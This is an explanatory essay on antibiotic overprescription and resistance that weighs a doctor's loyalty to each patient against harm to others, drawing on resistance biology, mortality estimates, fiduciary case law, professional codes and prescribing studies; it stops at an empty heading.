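# Antibiotic overprescription: how loyalty to each patient and herd can produce collective harm

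## Antibiotics, resistance and who decides on their use

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. They cure pneumonia and infected wounds, and surgeons and cancer doctors rely on them to protect patients whose treatment leaves them open to infection. Antibiotic use does a kind of harm that most other medicines don't, because it favours bacteria that can survive the drugs. Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to kill them or stop their growth. Overprescription is antibiotic use above the level that would be best for everyone, including future patients.

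Many of the people who decide on antibiotic use act for somebody else. A doctor acts for a patient, under a legal and professional duty of loyalty, and a vet acts for a farmer. Economists and lawyers call the person who acts the agent, and the person they act for the principal. One explanation of how resistance became so common is that agents served their principals well, one at a time and in good faith, but together damaged something everyone needs, effective antibiotics. A less flattering explanation is that much of the excess use came from fear, habit, money and error, and didn't help the principals either.

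Suppose a woman of 70 comes to a clinic one evening with a high fever, shivering and pain in her side. The doctor suspects a kidney infection but cannot be sure that bacteria are the cause, let alone which bacteria. Testing a urine sample could answer both questions, but not that evening. Standard tests of which drugs will work take 24 to 72 hours (Valavarasu, Marathe and colleagues, *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance*, 2026). A World Health Organization (WHO) survey also found that only 36% of countries had a national reference laboratory able to test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that the WHO monitors (reported in The Straits Times, *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*, 2026).

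So the doctor starts treatment on a best guess, which doctors call empirical treatment. A narrow-spectrum antibiotic, one that acts on few kinds of bacteria, would probably work. A broad-spectrum antibiotic acts on many kinds and is the safer bet for this woman tonight; if the infection has reached her blood, the difference could be her life. The doctor picks the broad one, and it is hard to fault the choice from her bedside. But the drug also reaches the bacteria in her gut, which had nothing to do with the fever, and the hardier ones survive. Months later somebody she has never met may catch them. That person bears an externality: a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it. (Benefits count too. Curing a contagious infection protects the people who would have caught it.)

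### How bacteria come to resist a drug

Antibiotics work because bacteria have parts that human cells lack or build differently. Penicillin stops bacteria from building sound cell walls, so they burst. Other antibiotics block the machinery bacteria use to make proteins or copy their DNA. Viruses have none of these parts, so antibiotics do nothing against a cold or the flu.

Antibiotic resistance is a change in bacteria, though people sometimes speak of the body "getting used to" the drugs. A resistant bacterium may make an enzyme that breaks the drug up, pump the drug out, or have a slightly altered version of the part that the drug attacks. It can acquire such a trait through a mutation, which is a chance change in its own DNA, or by picking up a gene from another bacterium, sometimes one of a different species. Resistance in a harmless gut bacterium therefore matters, because the gene can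 pass to a dangerous one.

Treatment then changes which bacteria survive. Suppose a patch of gut holds a million bacteria of one species, and ten of them happen to be resistant. Without an antibiotic, the ten have no advantage and stay rare. A course of treatment kills nearly all the others. The ten now have the space and food to themselves, and their descendants may soon make up much of the population. Antibiotic use thus gives resistant bacteria an advantage over susceptible ones, which biologists call selection pressure.

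Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that doses too small to clear an infection would breed resistant microbes, and he held the "thoughtless person playing with penicillin" morally responsible for any deaths those microbes caused. His warning persists in the idea that resistance comes from patients who fail to finish the course. Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, argue that Fleming's account is accurate only in a narrow set of situations. By their reading of the evidence, the vast majority of the resistance that human treatment causes arises in bacteria that live harmlessly in and on the body and were not the target of the treatment. This is called bystander selection. It is stronger with broad-spectrum drugs and seems to grow with longer courses. If they are right, treatment adds to resistance even when the doctor is careful and the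 patient follows instructions.

### How resistant bacteria spread

Jamrozik and Heriot point out that healthy people often carry resistant bacteria for years without symptoms. People who have taken no antibiotics can pick up these bacteria from other people, animals or their surroundings. Good sanitation and infection control in hospitals can greatly reduce this spread, so the harm from a given prescription depends partly on where the patient lives.

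Resistance also spreads through farms. Farmers have routinely given antibiotics to animals since the 1950s, and *Antimicrobial Resistance and Clonal Lineages of Escherichia coli from Food-Producing Animals* (2023) describes resistant bacteria reaching people through food, contact with animals and the environment. About 75% of the antibiotics given to livestock pass into their waste, according to *Plant-Based Diets and Climate Change, A Perspective for Infectious Disease Providers* (2025). Farmers then spread the manure on fields, and some of it runs off into water, where the drugs can continue to select for resistance. Bacteria and their genes also move from people to animals.

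The World Health Assembly's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) adds waste from drug factories, hospitals and households to the sources of resistance, and adds international travel and trade in food and live animals to the routes by which it spreads. A country that uses antibiotics sparingly can therefore still import resistance from one that does not.

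### How many people die

The most recent worldwide estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that estimates what people die of in every country. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to bacterial resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. WHO officials were still using these figures in November 2026.

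The attributable count is the estimated number of deaths that would have been avoided if every resistant infection had instead been the same infection with bacteria that the drugs could kill. The associated count is the estimated number that would have been avoided if the people with resistant infections had had no infection at all. Suppose that 30 out of 100 patients with a resistant bloodstream infection die, compared with 22 out of 100 similar patients with a treatable strain. All 30 deaths are associated with resistance, and 8 are attributable to it.

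The larger count thus includes the smaller one. News reports get this wrong fairly often. The Straits Times, for example, reported that resistance caused over a million deaths and was linked to 4.7 million "others", which counts the first group twice.

The attributable count is the better measure of the harm resistance does, since people would still catch infections in a world without resistance. But it doesn't measure deaths from overprescription, because some resistance would exist even if every doctor prescribed perfectly. Lower antibiotic use may reduce deaths only modestly. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) associates a 10% cut in use with about 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year.

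Nobody counted the 1.14 million one by one. Naghavi and colleagues built the number up in steps:

- how many deaths involved sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that an infection can set off
- what share of those came from each type of infection, such as pneumonia
- what share of each type came from each bacterium
- how often that bacterium was resistant to a given drug
- how much resistance raised the risk of dying

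The researchers had 520 million records, but these were very unevenly spread. For the early steps, on sepsis and types of infection, the data came from only 23 countries, and the researchers used statistical models to fill in the rest. The last step is difficult even with good records, because patients with resistant infections are often very ill already. *Reassessing sepsis research* (2025) calls it very difficult to tell whether patients died because of resistance or just had a resistant infection when they died.

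The estimate could well be too low in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) summarises research that followed 10,000 patients across 19 Asian countries. Resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than estimated from the population models.

Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by over 80% among people aged 70 and older. Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance and 8.22 million associated with it in 2050. They also estimated that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could together prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. In much of the world, people still die because they cannot get the right antibiotic, and a general campaign to reduce antibiotic use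 could make this problem worse.

The WHO's surveillance measures how common resistance is but does not count deaths. Its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections, with 104 countries reporting in 2023. In that year, one in six confirmed infections was resistant to standard antibiotics. This share does not describe all infections worldwide. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* (2026) cautions that the figure covers eight common disease-causing bacteria, that 48% of countries did not report, and that about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data. Doctors are also probably more likely to order a test when a first treatment has failed, which would raise the figure.

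Resistance is more common for particular combinations of bacteria and drugs. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) cites WHO figures showing that 44.8% of *Escherichia coli* and 55.2% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* are resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that hospitals rely on heavily. *E. coli* is the usual cause of kidney infections, so the doctor with the feverish patient has reason to worry that a standard antibiotic will fail.

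### Who decides, and where the drugs go

In most health systems, patients need a prescription to get an antibiotic, usually from a doctor but in some places from a nurse, dentist or pharmacist. Where shops sell antibiotics without a prescription, the patient or a parent decides, perhaps with advice from the seller.

Several groups influence decisions about antibiotics on farms. *The Use of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in Veterinary Medicine* (2023) treats vets as the main actors, alongside animal owners, laboratories, regulators and drug companies. Farmers need a vet's prescription in some countries but can buy antibiotics without one in others. Antibiotics also have more uses on farms than in human medicine. Farmers treat sick animals, but they also treat whole groups after a few animals fall ill, or before any do, and in some countries they still give healthy animals low doses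 to make them grow faster.

By weight, animals receive most of the world's antibiotics. *Artificial intelligence-driven phage therapy in veterinary medicine* (2026) puts food-producing animals' share of antimicrobials (the wider class of drugs against microbes, which includes antibiotics) at about 73%, and Nunan (2026), in *Is Europe losing its focus on reducing farm antibiotic use?*, puts their share of antibiotics at about 70%. Both figures are rough. Europe has better records, and the split there is more even. In 29 countries in 2021, people took 38% of the tonnage and food animals 62%, according to *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance in bacteria from humans and food-producing animals* (2024), a joint report by EU agencies. People made up only 34% of the combined body weight, so they seem to have taken slightly more per kilogram than livestock did, though the agencies urge great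 care with that comparison.

In 85 countries that reported consistently, antibiotic use on farms fell from 102 milligrams per kilogram of animal in 2020 to 97 in 2022, according to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2025). Growing demand for meat could reverse this decline. According to the World Health Assembly draft, use could rise by 29.5% between 2019 and 2040, to about 142,000 tonnes a year. Tonnage is a poor measure of harm, because people depend on some drugs more than others and bacteria reach people more easily from some farms than from others.

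Sixty countries and territories reported 16.6 billion daily doses of antibiotics for human use in 2022, according to *WHO: Global data highlight overuse of broad-spectrum antibiotics*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Most human use takes place outside hospitals. Jamrozik and Heriot think that this everyday use, much of it for mild illness, probably generates more resistance than the repeated heavy treatment of hospital patients. The typical decision is therefore more likely to concern a cough or a sore throat than a case like that of the woman with the fever. The patient then has less to gain from antibiotics, so loyalty to the patient is a weaker justification for prescribing them.

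### Why one doctor's restraint changes so little

If the doctor had chosen the narrow drug, the woman would have run a slightly higher risk that night and gained very little in return, because the resistance she meets in later life depends mostly on what thousands of other prescribers, patients and farmers do. The same is true for every other doctor's patient. Each doctor can do best by the patient in the room by prescribing generously, but when all doctors do so, every patient ends up with drugs that work less well. This is a social dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each party's own side leaves all of them worse off when everyone makes it.

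These terms fit some deciders better than others. A man who buys his own antibiotics at a market stall has no agent, but the externality is the same. A farmer looks after the herd and also owns and sells it, so concern for the animals is hard to separate from concern for income. A vet treats the animal and bills the farmer.

The definition also requires that the antibiotic do the principal some good. An antibiotic for a cold doesn't help the patient, may cause side effects, and exposes other people to resistance. Jamrozik and Heriot say that prescriptions that benefit neither the patient nor the community are common. Such a prescription is a mistake even when judged only by the patient's interests, so a doctor more loyal to the patient would not write it.

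## What a doctor owes the patient and what is owed to everyone else

The decision is harder when an antibiotic helps the patient, perhaps only a little, but adds to a risk that strangers bear. What the doctor should do then depends on what loyalty to a patient requires, and courts, professional bodies and ethicists disagree about that.

### Loyalty in law

A fiduciary is a person who holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, guardians and lawyers are standard examples. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), Justice La Forest quoted an earlier judgment that a fiduciary relationship exists when one party must act for the other's benefit and has discretion in how to do it. Medicine seems to meet both conditions. A patient with a fever usually can't tell whether the doctor has picked the right drug, and in most places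 can't get the drug without a prescription.

In the Canadian case, Margaret MacDonald had stopped taking thyroid pills on the advice of a new doctor, Elizabeth McInerney, and asked to see her whole medical file. McInerney copied her own notes but withheld the reports other doctors had sent her. The court sided with MacDonald, holding that doctors owe their patients "utmost good faith and loyalty" and that a patient who cannot see the records may be unable to find out whether the doctor has kept to that duty. According to *The Fiduciary Nature of the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (2022), a note by the law firm Hull & Hull, Ontario's Court of Appeal has since called doctors fiduciaries "per se". This means the duty comes with the relationship itself. But in MacDonald's case, La Forest added that a relationship can be fiduciary for some purposes and not for others.

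In the United States this is mostly a matter of state law, and the best-known case is from California. John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor, David Golde, advised him to have his spleen removed. By Moore's account, Golde had already arranged to take pieces of it for research and never told him. Golde later grew a line of cells from Moore's blood. The University of California patented it, and a biotechnology company gave Golde a consultancy and rights to 75,000 shares. The operation helped Moore, but the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) that this was no defence. A doctor who asks for consent must disclose any personal interest, financial or scientific, that may affect the medical advice. A footnote in the ruling explains that "fiduciary" here means only that the doctor must disclose all the facts that matter to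 the patient's decision. *Lean on Me*, an article in the Washington University Law Review, finds that American courts widely acknowledge that doctors have a fiduciary duty but seldom apply it.

English judges have been less willing to call doctors fiduciaries. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors* (1985). An operation on Mrs Sidaway's neck had left her partly paralysed, and the trial judge found that the surgeon had probably not mentioned the risk to her spinal cord, which was below 1%. Her lawyers argued that he owed her a fiduciary duty. Lord Scarman rejected the comparison with solicitors and trustees, though he called the relationship between doctor and patient "a very special one". Doctors in England instead owe a duty of care, which patients enforce by suing for negligence. Treatment usually meets the standard if a responsible body of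 doctors accepts the practice, even if other doctors do things differently. The UK Supreme Court tightened the rules on warning patients about risks in 2015, but a patient who wasn't warned still has to sue for negligence.

All three cases are about what the doctor must tell or show the patient, and none involves a choice between the patient's health and somebody else's. Golde's conflict of interest came from his own research and shares, whereas a doctor who picks a narrow-spectrum antibiotic to slow resistance gains nothing personally. So fiduciary law, at least as these courts have applied it, leaves the antibiotic question largely open.

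The English test of negligence probably matters more in practice. If responsible doctors routinely start with the narrow drug for a given infection, a doctor who does the same is unlikely to be negligent, even if the broad drug would have been very slightly safer for that patient. The Californian court, though, held that a reasonable patient would want to know when something other than the patient's own health has influenced the advice. The ruling covers only the doctor's personal interests, but its reasoning seems to imply that a doctor who holds back a drug for the public's sake should tell the patient.

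### What the professional codes ask for

The Declaration of Geneva is a pledge for doctors that the World Medical Association adopted in 1948 and last amended in 2017. People usually quote the line "The health and well-being of my patient will be my first consideration". The line before it dedicates the doctor's life to the service of humanity. A first consideration needn't be the only one, but the pledge doesn't specify what comes second or how much weight it should have.

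The WMA's International Code of Medical Ethics is more explicit about duties to other people. Under the code, doctors have a responsibility to society as a whole, "including future generations", and should use resources for the patient's benefit in keeping with prudent stewardship of what everyone shares. The phrase about future generations fits antibiotics well. But the code also commits doctors to the "primacy" of the patient's health, in words that the WMA (2025) quotes in its principles for medical research. Together, these passages establish that doctors owe something to everyone else but more to the patient.

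The American Medical Association (AMA) calls the two obligations compatible. In its opinion *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022), it states that a doctor's primary obligation is to the individual patient, but that doctors must also be "prudent stewards" of shared resources. At the meeting that adopted the policy, some members objected that it could wrongly limit doctors' ability to speak up for individual patients, according to the association's newspaper (O'Reilly, 2012).

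The most concrete rule in O'Reilly's report is that doctors should recommend the cheaper of two options when both offer a "similar likelihood" of benefit. That rule is compatible with loyalty because the patient gives up nothing. The equivalent for antibiotics would be to use the narrow drug or the short course whenever it works as well as the broad drug or the long course. This would rule out a lot of prescribing, but it doesn't help the doctor with the feverish 70-year-old, who can't yet tell whether the two drugs would work equally well for her. The AMA also says the profession as a whole should lobby for changes such as medical liability reform, in effect admitting that a doctor at the bedside may not be free to act as a good steward.

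### The doctor as double agent

Doctors first had this argument about money in the early 1980s, when American insurers and the government were trying to slow the growth of medical spending and some commentators wanted doctors to weigh the cost to society before ordering a test or treatment. Norman Levinsky, a Boston physician, objected in *The Doctor's Master* (1984) that doctors must do everything they believe may benefit each patient, without regard to cost. He compared them to defence lawyers, who don't cut a trial short because it is expensive for the public. In his view, society may decide to spend less on medicine, but a doctor treating a patient should not make that decision for it. Marcia Angell, an editor at the New England Journal of Medicine, gave the dispute its name in *The Doctor as Double Agent* (1993). She used the term for doctors who must answer to both the patient and the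 wider community, and argued that doctors should refuse the role.

Much of the case for refusing it rests on trust. In *McInerney*, La Forest argued that patients who trust their doctor say more, which helps the doctor diagnose them. A patient who suspects that the doctor also works for the insurer has a reason to hold back or exaggerate.

The argument is weaker in one respect when applied to antibiotics. Money that a doctor saves on one patient may never reach another, since an insurer may keep it, but when a patient skips an antibiotic, the bacteria in that patient's body escape the selection pressure whatever anyone else does. The two cases also differ morally. An expensive scan leaves less of a shared budget for others, whereas an antibiotic can help create the infection that kills them, and most people think causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit.

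The comparison with lawyers is also incomplete. A defence lawyer can focus solely on the client's interests because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge decides. When a doctor and a patient agree on an antibiotic, nobody in the room represents the people who may later catch resistant bacteria.

### Exceptions that doctors already accept

Doctors already put the public ahead of the patient with some infections. In most countries, a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis or measles has to report the case to the health authorities, whether or not the patient agrees. The authorities can sometimes isolate a patient who might infect others. In *McInerney*, the Supreme Court of Canada cited a 1928 judgment and accepted the general principle that a patient's right to secrecy can give way when the safety of other people, or of the public, is a strong enough reason.

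These exceptions make it hard to maintain that loyalty to a patient is absolute, but they aren't enough to justify withholding a useful antibiotic. Reporting a patient to the authorities usually takes away some privacy, while withholding a drug could harm the patient's health. The people at risk from an untreated case of tuberculosis are often family and workmates, whom officials can trace and test, while the people at risk from one more course of antibiotics could be anybody. The law on reporting also lists the diseases in advance and applies to every doctor, so a patient with measles fares no worse for having a conscientious one. A doctor who privately decides to be sparing with antibiotics imposes that rule only on his or her own patients.

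### Who should weigh the patient against everyone else

In *The international dimensions of antimicrobial resistance*, Krockow and Tarrant (2019) set out most of the arguments specific to antibiotics. They say most doctors see protecting current patients as their main duty. Krockow and Tarrant regard overuse as a rational response to that duty and to how little a doctor often knows at the start of treatment.

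There are good reasons to think the patient simply comes first. The patient is present, frightened and asking for help, and the doctor accepted the job, while the harm to others is real but impossible to trace. Defenders of this view still have to explain why people should count for less because nobody can identify them yet. Krockow and Tarrant argue that future patients have the same moral standing and the same claim on drugs that work. They add that growing resistance will harm poorer people most, because they have fewer alternative drugs when the usual one fails.

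The patient-first view is most uncomfortable near the end of life. Suppose doctors expect a patient to die within days, and a last-resort antibiotic might ease the patient's infection. Side effects hardly matter, since the patient probably won't live long enough to suffer them. If somebody else pays for the drug, the only reasons to withhold it concern other people. Infectious disease specialists, whom other doctors call in for difficult infections, face this conflict routinely. Hospitals want them to rein in antibiotic use and also to find the most effective drug for the sickest patients. Sometimes no decision satisfies both demands.

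Other ethicists think the doctor must weigh both sides, and Foster and Grundmann go further and argue for putting society first. Krockow and Tarrant draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if we didn't know our own position in society. Someone choosing a rule for antibiotics this way wouldn't know whether they would be a patient with symptoms today, a patient ten years from now, or somebody who never catches anything. Krockow and Tarrant think most people in that position would agree to limit antibiotic use now to keep the drugs working. They allow an exception for emergencies such as severe sepsis, where quick treatment with a broad-spectrum drug could prevent an almost certain death.

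Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving 10,000 patients with a mild infection the broad drug instead of the narrow one prevents one death among them, but the extra resistance later kills three other people. Someone who might turn out to be any of these people should prefer the narrow drug. If the 10,000 instead have severe sepsis, and the broad drug prevents 500 deaths among them while the extra resistance still kills three others, the broad drug is clearly better. The same reasoning supports restraint in mild cases and broad treatment in severe ones, so the emergency may not need to be an exception.

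But nobody can say with confidence how many later deaths follow from 10,000 courses of a given drug in a given town, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient is badly placed to estimate it. Two careful doctors would reach different answers, so a patient's risk would depend on which of them was on duty. Krockow and Tarrant acknowledge that weighing could put current patients at slightly higher risk without their agreement, and that this could damage trust. If the doctor does ask for agreement, many patients will presumably refuse.

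Both difficulties suggest that limits should be set outside the consultation. Krockow and Tarrant describe recommendations for collective decisions, through agreed guidelines and systems that support prescribing, so that doctors don't have to balance the risks in every encounter. An institution decides which drugs are available for which conditions, and the doctor does the best possible for the patient within those limits. A hospital might require approval for certain drugs, or a government might tax antibiotics. Levinsky could have accepted much of this, since he objected to doctors rationing at the bedside and not to society setting limits. Shared limits are fairer, because patients with the same condition face the same rule. A rule that covers thousands of doctors could also make a measurable difference.

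Somebody still has to decide how much risk today's patients should run, usually a committee of doctors, so a critic might say that the dilemma remains. But a committee has advantages over a doctor on a night shift. It can look at local data on resistance, publish its reasons and take its time, and no member has a particular patient waiting.

A more serious weakness is that guidelines depend on the doctor's description of the case. If a rule reserves a drug for severe infections, a doctor who is loyal only to the patient has a motive to call the infection severe. Loyalty within limits works only if doctors feel some obligation to respect the limits when nobody is checking. So the arrangement can reduce the doctor's role in protecting the public as well as the patient, but a little of that role remains.

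### A reason or a duty

Rieder and Modlin argued in 2024 that having a reason to help avoid a collective harm differs from having a duty to do so. Neglecting a duty is wrong unless the person has a weightier duty or a good excuse. A reason only counts in favour of an action. For example, someone walking past a charity collector has a reason to give, but most of us don't think that everyone who walks on has done wrong.

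The distinction suits antibiotics because a single prescription contributes so little to the collective harm. It is hard to say that a doctor wronged anyone in particular by writing one more, so it is hard to find a duty strong enough to compete with the duty to the patient. But the doctor can still have a reason to hold back. The doctor's clear duty to protect the feverish woman outweighs that reason. The reason may be enough to decide against prescribing when a patient has an ear infection that would almost certainly clear up without treatment, and an antibiotic might shorten the pain by a few hours.

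One can object that a tiny contribution isn't the same as none. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a million courses of a drug lead to 100 deaths. Each course then carries an average risk of one death in 10,000, and we normally think people have a duty not to impose risks of that size on others for a trivial benefit. On that view, whether the doctor has a duty to avoid imposing the risk, or only a reason to, depends on how large the risk per course is. It is much easier to argue that a health ministry has a real duty than that a family doctor does, because an institution's choices visibly change the total harm.

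### What the public thinks doctors should do

For *Impartiality and infectious disease*, Dao, Douglas and colleagues surveyed 158 members of the US public online. They asked what priority doctors should give to individual patients and to society, first in general and then when prescribing antibiotics, given the problem of resistance. They also varied whether respondents were asked to imagine themselves as the patient.

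| Whom should doctors put first? | In general | When resistance is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The individual patient | 50.3% | 39.2% |
| Society | 32.0% | 45.5% |

Respondents were significantly less willing to put society first when they imagined being the patient, both in general (p = .001) and on antibiotic resistance (p = .006).

Dao and colleagues conclude that support for putting society first grows as people come closer to the standpoint of an informed and impartial observer, and that this should carry some weight in antibiotic policy. The shift is interesting, but the sample is small. On the question about resistance, only about ten more people put society first than put the patient first, which could easily be chance. The percentages also don't show how much extra risk to a patient the respondents would accept. Someone might put society first when the patient has a sore throat but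 not when the patient has suspected sepsis.

There is also the philosophical objection that whether a doctor should be impartial is what the two sides disagree about. Levinsky would have said that patients need a doctor who is on their side. Impartial people could agree with him, because they might want society to limit antibiotics but still want a doctor who thinks only of them when they fall ill.

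## When an antibiotic helps the patient who takes it

Loyalty to the patient can lead to overprescription only where the drug does the patient some good. Patients fall into three rough groups. Those with viral illnesses gain nothing from an antibiotic, and those with mild infections that usually clear up on their own gain a little. Those who may have a severe infection, like the 70-year-old with the fever, can expect to gain a great deal, although some will turn out not to have needed the drug.

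An unnecessary prescription has to mean one with no *expected* net benefit, because in severe but uncertain cases like these, the doctor decides before the test results arrive. If the woman's fever turns out to be viral, the antibiotic won't have helped her, but giving it will still have been the right decision.

### Prescriptions that don't help

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, estimates in *Improve Outpatient Antibiotic Use* (2026) that at least 28% of antibiotic prescriptions from US doctors' offices and emergency departments are unnecessary. CDC also reports that US pharmacies dispensed 752 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 people in 2024. If 28% of those were unnecessary, that would be about one unnecessary course a year for every five people.

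Estimates like this can mislead because they usually rest on the diagnosis that the doctor recorded. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of US emergency departments in which 27.6% of visits with an antibiotic prescription looked inappropriate. In 46% of those, the recorded diagnosis had nothing to do with antibiotics, so the error may have been in the record, not the prescription. Reading the full notes is slower but more reliable. *Appropriateness of Ambulatory Antibiotic Prescriptions Given Outside of Formal Patient-Clinician Encounters* used this method for 859 prescriptions from four primary care practices. It found a reason for an antibiotic in 70.3% of prescriptions from appointments and 52.2% of those that doctors issued without one. An estimate that just under a third of prescriptions are inappropriate therefore seems about right for ordinary appointments.

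It is hard to tell whether unnecessary prescribing is falling. Kim, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Changes in Antibiotic Use in the Outpatient Setting*, compared US insurance records from 2019 and 2022. Prescribing for conditions that don't call for antibiotics fell by 47% among adults aged 20 to 64, and by 34% among children and people aged 65 or older. But their list of such conditions includes COVID-19, which American doctors weren't seeing in 2019. Millions of COVID-19 visits could have lowered the average even if doctors treated bronchitis as before. The University of Michigan's *Rise seen in use of antibiotics for conditions they can't treat* reports that, among 37.5 million insured Americans, the percentage getting antibiotics for inappropriate reasons dipped early in the pandemic and then rose again.

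In some countries, most antibiotic prescriptions are unnecessary. *Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing and its determinants among outpatient children* covers 11,762 consultations in Cambodia, Madagascar and Senegal. Of the consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 76.5% didn't require one.

### Mild infections

Researchers often express a small benefit as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a drug for one of them to do better than without it. The Italian guideline *Treatment of acute pharyngitis in children* summarises a systematic review by Spinks and colleagues, which pooled 27 studies of sore throat. The number needed to treat was 6 when a swab showed group A streptococcus ("strep"), the bacterium doctors worry about most, and 21 when it didn't. The benefit was relief from symptoms on the third day of an illness that usually gets better by itself.

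Antibiotics can also prevent complications. *Antibiotics for the primary prevention of acute rheumatic fever* (2005), a meta-analysis of ten studies, found that treating 53 people with suspected strep throat prevented one case of rheumatic fever, a disease that can follow strep throat and damage the heart. That is a strong reason to prescribe where rheumatic fever is still common. But 2.4% of the untreated patients in those studies developed it, far more than a doctor in a rich country would expect today, so the number needed to treat in rich countries must be much higher.

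Other complications are rarer still. Gulliford, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Safety of reduced antibiotic prescribing for self limiting respiratory tract infections*, cite an earlier study of British GP records by Petersen and colleagues. That study covered abscesses beside the tonsils after a sore throat, and mastoiditis (an infection of the bone behind the ear) after an ear infection. Doctors would generally have to treat more than 4,000 people to prevent one such complication. The exception was pneumonia, for which 39 prescriptions might prevent one case among people aged 65 or over.

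Chest infections are therefore a stronger case for treatment than colds. Fahmi, Palin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the impact of COVID-19 pandemic on hospital admission*, examined 12.7 million common infections among adults in England. Patients with a chest infection who got an antibiotic were about a third as likely to enter hospital in the next 30 days as those who didn't. For upper respiratory infections, such as colds and sore throats, antibiotics made no useful difference. The data came from ordinary patient records, not a trial, and the size of the chest result is suspect. A GP who sends a very ill patient straight to hospital may not write a prescription, and that patient then counts as an untreated person who was admitted.

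Doctors often prescribe antibiotics even for mild infections. According to figures cited by Gulliford and colleagues, British GPs prescribed them for 40% of sore throats, 70% of ear infections and 90% of sinus infections. Overall, they prescribed antibiotics at about half of consultations for respiratory infections, while Dutch doctors prescribed them for 22.5% of episodes.

### Suspected sepsis

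Sepsis leads to more than 200,000 hospital admissions and up to 59,000 deaths a year in England, according to Gulliford, Charlton and colleagues (2020), in *Probability of sepsis after infection consultations in primary care*. They used the records of 706 British practices to estimate how many antibiotic prescriptions it takes to prevent one case. For boys under five the answer was almost 30,000, and for men aged 85 or over it was 262. The type of infection mattered too. These are the estimates for patients aged 65 to 74:

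| Infection | Prescriptions to prevent one case of sepsis, men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 1,257 | 2,278 |
| Skin | 503 | 784 |
| Urinary | 121 | 284 |

A 70-year-old woman with an ordinary bladder infection belongs in the bottom right corner. The woman in the clinic has signs of something worse, so her number is presumably much smaller, and sepsis could kill her before the laboratory results arrive.

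The true numbers may be somewhat higher than those in the table. Among men aged 85 and over, sepsis followed 0.46% of infection consultations without an antibiotic and 0.08% of those with one. That is a very large effect for a GP's prescription, and some of it could again come from very ill patients going straight to hospital. It would be unethical to settle the question by withholding antibiotics from people who may have sepsis.

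Early treatment also means treating some people who turn out not to need it. Almost one in three Americans on haemodialysis (treatment in which a machine does the work of failed kidneys) receives an intravenous antibiotic each year, and the CDC estimates that nearly half of those antibiotics may be unnecessary. Since these patients are prone to serious infections, many of those prescriptions were probably reasonable when the doctor wrote them.

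Evidence from England suggests that doctors mostly don't prescribe more antibiotics to the patients with the most to lose, as they would if loyalty to each patient drove prescribing. In *Antibiotics for common infections in primary care*, Fahmi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated each patient's risk of going to hospital if untreated, across 15.7 million infections. Among people with upper respiratory infections, the tenth at highest risk went to hospital about 25 times as often as the tenth at lowest risk. Yet 63% of the highest-risk group got an antibiotic, compared with 54% of the lowest-risk group. For chest and urinary infections, the chance of getting one was unrelated to risk. The researchers used facts such as age and other illnesses but couldn't see how ill a patient looked, so some doctors may have had better reasons than the data show. Even so, this pattern is hard to reconcile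 with doctors carefully weighing each patient's interests.

### Harms to the same patient

Antibiotics commonly cause rashes, vomiting and diarrhoea. Gulliford and colleagues (2016) estimate that these side effects occur in up to about 10% of GP patients given antibiotics for respiratory infections. Jamrozik and Heriot also list allergic reactions, organ damage and a higher incidence of inflammatory bowel disease. These risks are much the same whether or not the patient needed the drug, so the balance of benefit and harm gets worse as doctors prescribe to patients with less to gain.

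Side effects alone can be reason enough not to take an antibiotic for a sore throat. Of 100 people without strep who take one, about 5 feel better on day three because of it, and up to 10 may have a side effect. Of 100 people with strep, about 17 feel better on day three because of the antibiotic. A doctor who cared only about the patient would probably give most people without strep a painkiller instead.

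One of the more serious harms is infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can multiply when an antibiotic kills its competitors. It causes diarrhoea that is sometimes fatal. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing for Adults Comes With Increased Risks* reports that adults with a sore throat had almost three times the risk of this infection if their doctor prescribed an antibiotic other than penicillin or amoxicillin. Many patients don't get those two drugs because they are wrongly thought to be allergic. About 10% of Americans report a penicillin allergy, but according to the CDC, fewer than 1% have one.

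The patient may also keep the resistant bacteria. People who have recently taken antibiotics are much more likely than others to carry resistant bacteria, according to Jamrozik and Heriot, who cite a systematic review by Costelloe and colleagues (2010) among other work. This effect can last up to 12 months after treatment for a respiratory or urinary infection, according to *Electronically delivered, multicomponent intervention to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections*. Some of the harm from resistance therefore falls on the person who took the drug, and a doctor loyal to that patient has a reason to consider it.

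### A worked example

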